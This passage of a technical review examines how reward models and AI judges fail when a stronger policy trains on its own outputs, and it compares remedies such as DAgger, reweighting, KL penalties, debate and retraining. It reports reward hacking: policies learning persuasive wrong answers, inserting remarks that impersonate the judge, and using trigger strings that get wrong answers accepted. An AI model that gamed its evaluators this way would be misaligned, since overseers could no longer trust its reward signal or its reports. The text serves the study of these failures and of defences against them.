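Burns and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a policy, but they list that test as future work. Even a PGR of 100% wouldn't guarantee that the policy training would succeed, because it would only mean that the reward model was as accurate as one trained on correct labels. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on correct labels, and policies still overoptimised them.

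*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests weakly supervised reward models on kinds of preference that differ from those in their training data. This is a harder test than new pairs from the same source, but researchers choose the shift in advance, whereas a policy in training would shift its outputs towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### A theory of why students beat their supervisors

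Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct mistakes that its supervisor makes every time. (This is a different Lang from the one who analysed hidden error messages.) In their example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible".

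The rule would label "an incredible waste of time" positive, which is wrong, and "a horrible waste of time" negative, which is right. A student that gives close paraphrases the same label can't copy the first label without mislabelling the second phrase. If enough of the rule's mistakes have correctly labelled close paraphrases, such a student has to correct many of those mistakes to fit the labels well.

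Lang and colleagues call the required property expansion. Take all the reviews of one true class that the rule labels. Let α, which must be below 1/2, be the share it gets wrong, and let U be a set of correctly labelled reviews. Expansion with strength c means that, for every U above a minimum size,

share of mislabelled reviews with a neighbour in U > c × share of correctly labelled reviews in U

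(The theorem needs this only for sets that some available student would classify correctly and consistently.) If the student always gives neighbours the same label and doesn't disagree with the rule too often, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the rule + α(1 − 3c/2)

For one class of real reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, c was about 0.85, and the student disagreed with the rule on 12% of reviews. The bound was therefore 12% + 11% × (1 − 1.27), or about 9%, which is lower than the rule's error. A tighter version of the bound was 5%, and the student's actual error was 4%. For the other class, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and c was only about 0.5. The bound was 37% and the student's error was 35%, so the student did no better than the rule.

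A second theorem covers reviews that the rule leaves unlabelled, provided they have enough labelled neighbours. The student's error on these reviews was 16% for one class and 29% for the other. This is encouraging for outputs that never get feedback, since a label on one input can help the student with similar ones.

But every quantity in both theorems is a probability under one fixed distribution of inputs, and the rule alone decides which inputs get a label. If the inputs are the student's own outputs, training changes both α and c. For wrong outputs, α is the false-positive rate. In the earlier example with persuasive wrong answers, the policy's changes raised that rate from 11.4% to 56.2%, above the limit of 1/2. The value of c can also fall if the policy comes to favour mistakes with no correctly labelled neighbours. With c = 0, the bound for the first class of reviews would rise from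 9% to 23%.

Lang and colleagues show that researchers can estimate expansion from a sample, so a developer could in principle check it again on new outputs, but the check would only cover the policy that generated them. Later theory has mostly addressed other questions. For example, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies how regularising the two models affects the student in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

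### The same supervisor on fixed and new outputs

The closest experiment to a direct comparison is an additional one by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model to predict human preferences, then used its labels to train a 3-billion-parameter student. Their method, CW-DPO, modifies DPO to give more weight to pairs of responses that the smaller model scores far apart.

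This kind of supervision works well on fixed pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter student, CW-DPO scored 75.2% on a dataset of conversations and 64.4% on one of summaries, while ordinary DPO with human labels scored 71.1% and 61.2%. The score is how often a separate reward model rates the trained student's answer above the one the student gave before preference training.

The next table shows what happened with the 3-billion-parameter student when the supervisor labelled pairs that the student was writing during training.

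| Pairs | Source of labels | Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Weak supervisor | CW-DPO | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Student's own | Weak supervisor | CW-DPO | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Student's own | Weak supervisor | DPO | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Student's own | Existing reward model | DPO | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On summaries, the student trained on its own pairs ended up below 50%, meaning the separate reward model usually scored the student's answers from before this training higher. The existing reward model also had about 0.5 billion parameters, so small size alone can't explain the failure.

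Afzali and colleagues attribute the low scores to the change in inputs. The supervisor had learned only from the fixed dataset, and when the researchers mapped answers by content, the student's looked different from those in the dataset. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the supervisor's accuracy on the new pairs, and their main results come from single runs. The low scores could also partly reflect exploitation or other differences between the two ways of training.

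### A weaker judge in reinforcement learning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed a stronger model through a long training run with a weaker judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge read each solution to a competition-style mathematics problem eight times, without an answer key, and the reward was the share of its votes that accepted the solution.

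When the judge solved the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly lower, overtook the judge and peaked at 72.6%. Training with an answer key peaked at 77.3%. If we treat the judge's own accuracy as the supervisor's performance, the PGR at the peak was (72.6 − 66.7)/(77.3 − 66.7), or about 56%. (Kenton and colleagues report a figure of 45% for a debate method, but they measure it from the 72.6% that the judge alone achieved, so the two aren't comparable.)

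After the peak, the policy's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, so the judge's error rates must have changed. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily. The policy had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A dataset collected in advance would contain almost no such remarks, so an experiment on fixed inputs would probably have missed this weakness.

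### Does it matter that the judge is weaker?

Kenton and colleagues say that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They found that exploitation happened faster when they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, but this change affects both the judge's reliability and the gap between the judge and the policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics with different judges, 12 pairs in all. If the judge's lead over the policy determines how soon the policy exploits it, a larger lead should delay exploitation. In one preplanned comparison, the policy whose judge had the larger lead instead exploited it 3.5 times sooner. How far the exploitation eventually went depended on how well the judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones before training.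 With only 12 pairs, though, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations.

In one pair, the judge had 0.6 billion parameters and the policy had 1.5 billion. The judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. It also accepted 55% of wrong ones then, so J was 0.25. Late in training, it accepted 99% of wrong solutions, so J was at most 0.01. The policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5%. But a judge the same size as the policy did about as badly. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 56% to 98%, and the policy's accuracy fell to 43%. Wang says the first pair is not a clean test of a weaker judge, because the smaller model solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy, and came from a different model family.

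*RLSR* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50% to 67% on problems from an integration contest when trained with GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o solved only 42% of them itself. GPT-4o was weaker only at this task, and an integral is much easier to check than to find, since one can differentiate the answer. The Qwen model's score was still rising when training stopped, but a longer run might have peaked and declined, as Kenton and colleagues' did.

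Other recent methods use a weak model on a strong student's outputs without relying on it to judge whether they are correct. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, look at how training changed the weak model and strengthen the student's updates in the same direction. A separate verifier checks which answers are correct, so the student learns faster without being exposed to the weak model's labelling errors. *Allspark* (2026) describes a related method that builds a teacher by adding the weak model's learned changes to the strong model's own predictions. Neither method tests how well a weak model can judge a stronger one.

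### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares fixed and learner-generated data with everything else held constant. Afzali et al. used both kinds of data but did not measure error rates or establish a ceiling for the student's own pairs. Kenton et al. and Wang both measured the judge's reliability during training and included runs with correct rewards, but neither included runs on fixed outputs.

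A better experiment would use one frozen supervisor and several copies of one student, with the same number of labels and updates for each:

| Outputs that receive labels | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Sampled from the student before training | How much the student copies the supervisor's errors |
| Sampled from the student as it trains | The combined effect of copying and changing outputs |
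| Recorded from another student's run | Whether changing outputs do harm even when the student doesn't choose them |

Each row would need a second run with gold labels as its ceiling. Researchers would also measure the supervisor's false-positive and false-negative rates on the current outputs throughout each run, because a PGR measured only at the end can miss an earlier peak and decline. They would have to repeat the experiment with several students. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that success with noisy or proxy rewards depends heavily on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning, including whether its written reasoning supports its answers.

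## Which remedies address the shifting data, and which address the evaluator's errors?

Developers can deal with the shift in the data by collecting fresh labels, reweighting old ones or keeping the policy near its starting point. None of these corrects an evaluator that is wrong about the current outputs. Trusted verdicts, a retrained evaluator and critiques reduce the evaluator's errors, but the policy may then learn to exploit new ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that nobody has yet shown that a method can handle random, output-dependent and exploitable errors at once.

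### Labels where the learner goes

Robotics researchers faced the problem of shifting data before developers of language models did. In imitation learning, a learner trains to copy what an expert does in each situation. If a self-driving car trained this way drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches situations the expert never got into, so its training data contain no examples of how to recover.

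Suppose that, in a task of T steps, the learner errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert visits. If one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, a mistake at the first step can spoil T steps, one at the second T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is up to about εT²/2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and a mistake carries over to later items. With an error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100, and 17.7 in a sequence of 200.

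Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these labels to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them, and return to step 2.

To see why this helps, imagine that the expert performs the whole task, then that the learner takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds a cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and let ε now be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Adding up the T changes gives

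learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

If the expert can steer the car back within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T, but if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the total error of plain imitation can also grow only in proportion to T. This requires the logarithmic loss, which language model training normally uses, and a deterministic expert whose behaviour the learner can represent exactly with one policy for all steps. Under these conditions, labelling the situations the learner itself reaches brings no general improvement, although it can still help with particular kinds of policy.

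### Experts in unfamiliar situations

DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so it is of little use if the expert is wrong in the situations the learner reaches. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a pile. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations. For one policy, they then gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched videos of 40 attempts by the robot and marked what it should have done. The policies trained with these corrections succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for those trained on demonstrations alone.

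Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own steering in the labelling software. Their labels had a correlation with their actual movements of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Unfamiliar situations can't explain this mismatch, because the students were labelling their own demonstrations. They apparently found it hard to choose a movement without seeing its effect. The robot's attempts probably made labelling even harder, because they included situations that called for more difficult manoeuvres, such as backing away.

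On-policy distillation provides a similar test for language models. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at every position. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how well teachers could finish answers that a student had begun. They then retrained the teachers on such unfinished answers, rewarding correct results. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

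| Share of the student's answer that the teacher continues | Qwen3-4B, original → retrained | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% → 54.4% | 46.6% → 49.1% |
| 50% | 28.9% → 49.9% | 37.1% → 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% → 47.7% | 36.5% → 43.8% |

Students scored 0.8 to 3.8 points higher with retrained teachers than with the original ones. The experiment didn't test teachers on their own unfinished answers, so some of the original drop could come from having to continue a long text, whoever wrote it. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* that a teacher's accuracy fell along incorrect student answers and held steady along correct ones. This suggests that the student's mistakes matter more than the length of the text.

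In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the less reliable labels by training only on the first 20% of each answer. Together with changes to the loss, this raised average scores by up to 5.3 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. It also brought the student closer to the teacher on the remaining 80%.

### Preference labels in rounds

Developers apply the same idea to preferences by collecting comparisons of each new version's answers, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. *PILAF* (2025) describes this as the way RLHF works in practice and notes that some versions of DPO also gather new comparisons as the model changes.

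*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, annotators ranked answers to recent conversations, and the developers trained new reward models and then a new chat model. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased users' engagement in week-long controlled trials.

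Fresh comparisons keep the reward model up to date, but they don't make the annotators more accurate. To stop the reward model from learning to favour superficial features, the Meta team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. More labels from the same annotators would not have removed such a bias. The trials measured engagement, so they can't show whether the answers became more accurate.

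### Old labels with new weights

New labels are expensive, so some methods try to get more out of old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain the reward model on the original comparisons. They give each pair of answers, A and B, the weight

[π(A)/π₀(A)] × [π(B)/π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the answers. This helps when the reward model is too limited to score every kind of answer well, because it then concentrates on the kinds that the policy now writes. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, the method did better than standard RLHF without any new labels.

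The weights can grow quickly because each is the product of two ratios. If the policy has made both answers ten times as probable, their comparison counts 100 times as much. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 100 therefore requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

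Two other methods, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), adapt the reward model to the policy's latest outputs, also without new human labels. All three depend on the original labels being right. If annotators preferred a persuasive false argument and the policy now writes many like it, reweighting makes that mistake count more.

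### Limits on how far the policy moves

A KL penalty, early stopping or a pessimistic reward keeps the policy near outputs that the evaluator has already seen. This partly addresses both the shifting data and the evaluator's errors, because outputs that exploit a rare error can't become common if the policy hardly changes. These methods limit improvement most when the best policy is far from the data. If the reference model is right with probability p, a policy that is always right has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) from it. This minimum is 1.6 nats when p is 20% and 6.9 nats when p is 0.1%.

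A penalty that suits easy prompts can fail on hard ones. In the earlier example with persuasive wrong answers, 40% of the policy's answers were correct at first and 1% were persuasive but wrong. With a penalty of strength β = 0.125 (s = 8), the policy ended up right 96% of the time. If only 0.1% of answers to a harder prompt are correct at first, and 1% are again persuasive but wrong, the policy ends up right 6% of the time and persuasively wrong 85% of the time with the same judge and penalty. A penalty four times as strong limits persuasive wrong answers to 5%, but fewer than 0.5% of answers are correct.

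Early stopping involves the same trade-off, and knowing when to stop requires gold labels or an indirect warning sign, such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues proposed for rubric-based rewards.

Pessimistic methods rank options by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, so they can reject a better option that is less familiar. Suppose the data place the reward of a familiar option between 0.65 and 0.75, and that of a new option between 0.5 and 1. A pessimistic developer chooses the familiar option, and loses at least 0.2 in reward if the new one is worth 0.95.

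One practical form of pessimism is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. This fails if they all make the same mistake. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, for example, the scores from every reward model rose while the agent got worse. Judges can share mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

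### Occasional verdicts from a correct evaluator

A correct evaluator would solve both problems, but using one at every step usually takes too many resources. Egashira and colleagues tested using one occasionally, alternating their faulty arithmetic checkers with a correct one. Where the planted error had caused training to plateau, using the correct checker once every 10 steps meant that training was only delayed. Where the error had caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took a correct check every second step.

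In most cases, the policy kept the behaviour that triggered the error, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with sound working. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward, so nearly all further learning came from the steps with the correct checker. A developer could not then use the faulty checker to monitor the trained policy, because the checker would accept all its mistakes.

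With 256 answers per step, 500 steps of training would require 12,800 correct verdicts if they were used at one step in 10, and 64,000 if they were used at every second step. That many verdicts are easy to get for arithmetic, but not for work that only experts can judge. Choosing which answers to check may reduce the number needed. In a study of self-generated rewards that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

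### Retraining the evaluator

Developers can also search for an evaluator's mistakes and retrain it to avoid them, whereas the noise corrections in an earlier section leave its verdicts unchanged. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers looked for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other strings that got 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers past the retrained judges.

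Repairs to software tests and automatic graders can reduce the evaluator's errors, but they too cover only the weaknesses that somebody has found. In Zhang's study of weak tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In another study in the survey, stricter graders for agents that use tools cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate. Only seven of the survey's 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or with a few models.

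Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs can address both the shifting data and the evaluator's errors if the new labels are correct. Cui and colleagues' reward models became more accurate during training this way, but their labels came from an answer key or software tests.

### Critiques and debate

When nobody can supply correct verdicts, developers can try to help the existing evaluator. A second model can write a critique that points out a possible mistake for the evaluator to check. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the evaluator decides between them. Both methods assume that a mistake is easier to confirm once a model has pointed it out, and that the evaluator can recognise a false objection.

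A critic doesn't have to be very reliable to change what training rewards. Take the judge that accepts 95% of persuasive wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If a critic finds the flaw in 60% of the persuasive wrong answers, and the judge then accepts only 20% of those, the judge's overall acceptance rate for persuasive wrong answers falls to 50%. If the critic also raises a false objection to 20% of correct answers, and the judge rejects half of those, the acceptance rate for correct answers falls to 82%. Training then favours correct answers. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds as long as the critic finds more than about 17% of the flaws. The policy might still learn to write flaws that the critic misses.

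Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence from a training run. Their policy's peak accuracy was 72.6% with a judge alone and about 74.7% with debate, which closed 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that more persuasive arguments helped the judge when it heard both sides, which may explain the gain. The judges in both papers were language models, so it is unclear how much debate would help people whose verdicts train a policy.

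### When no single mistake matters much

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) that continual retraining can handle shifting data if the objective is good and a small number of decisions can't matter much. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining on new data corrects it before the losses become large.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano wants the system's total value to be within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. The average loss per decision is then of order ρk/√T. If k is 1,000 and we ignore constants, this is 10% of ρ after 100 million decisions and 1% after 10 billion.

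The argument resembles the proof for DAgger. Let U(y) be the value of output y if the system makes aligned decisions from then on. The total shortfall is the sum of U(y*) − U(y) over all T decisions, where y* is the aligned system's output and y is the actual one. Online learning theory bounds this sum at order √T for convex losses. A neural network's loss isn't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold if the aligned policy is easy enough to learn.

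Christiano assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the training signal gives each output its true value on average. Suppose the evaluator instead gives output y the value U(y) + e(y). Then

true shortfall = shortfall in the evaluator's scores + sum of [e(y) − e(y*)]

Retraining can make the first term small relative to T. The second term can keep growing in proportion to T if the evaluator overrates what the policy writes. With the judge from the last example, before the critic is added, a policy that writes only persuasive wrong answers scores 0.05 more per answer than one that is always right. Even if the evaluator's errors cancel out across all outputs, the second term can still grow because the policy moves towards the outputs the evaluator overrates.

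The argument still holds if the evaluator's errors are purely random. An output's average score is then FPR plus J times its true value, so the true shortfall is the shortfall in the scores divided by J. With J = 0.8, the true shortfall is 1.25 times the shortfall in the scores.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how the argument can fail in practice. Their judge scored new solutions throughout training, and no single mistake on a mathematics problem did any harm. But the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell, because the judge was wrong about the new solutions.

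The argument also requires that the system can't do anything irreversible before its developers retrain it. Christiano assumes this to get a simpler problem to solve first, and doesn't claim that it holds in practice. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Fresh labels from the same people would not reveal the decline.

### The remedies compared

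| Remedy | Problem it repairs | Premise it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the learner's own situations (DAgger) | Shifting data | The expert is right in those situations, and mistakes are recoverable | Proof of growth in proportion to T; worse than demonstrations in Laskey and colleagues' pilot study |
| Preference labels in rounds | Shifting data | Annotators judge the current outputs accurately | Higher engagement in seven of eight tested releases at Meta; no test of correctness |
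| Reweighted reward model | Shifting data | The original labels are right and cover the new outputs | Better than standard RLHF on two tasks for Ackermann and colleagues |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Both, in part | Good outputs are common enough near the starting policy | Limits exploitation, but can prevent learning on hard prompts |
| Pessimistic rewards | Shifting data | The evaluator's errors come from a lack of data, not from a consistent bias | Proofs, and sampling experiments by Huang and colleagues |
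| Alternation with a correct evaluator | Evaluator's errors | Correct verdicts are available often enough | Prevented plateaus and collapse on one arithmetic task; the trigger persisted |
| Retraining on discovered failures | Known evaluator errors | Somebody finds the failures before the policy exploits them | Far fewer false positives in one study, but new strings still fooled the judges |
| Retraining on current outputs with correct labels | Both | An answer key or reliable tests exist | Reward models became more accurate in Cui and colleagues' experiments |
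| Critiques and debate | Evaluator's errors | Mistakes are easier to confirm than to find | Debate closed 45% of the gap to an answer key, with a language model as judge |
| Noise-corrected losses | Random evaluator errors | The error rates are known and the same for every output | Often helped with random errors; the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys |
| Continual relabelling when stakes are low | Shifting data | The evaluator is right on average about each output, and no mistake is irreversible | An argument based on convex losses; no proof for neural networks |
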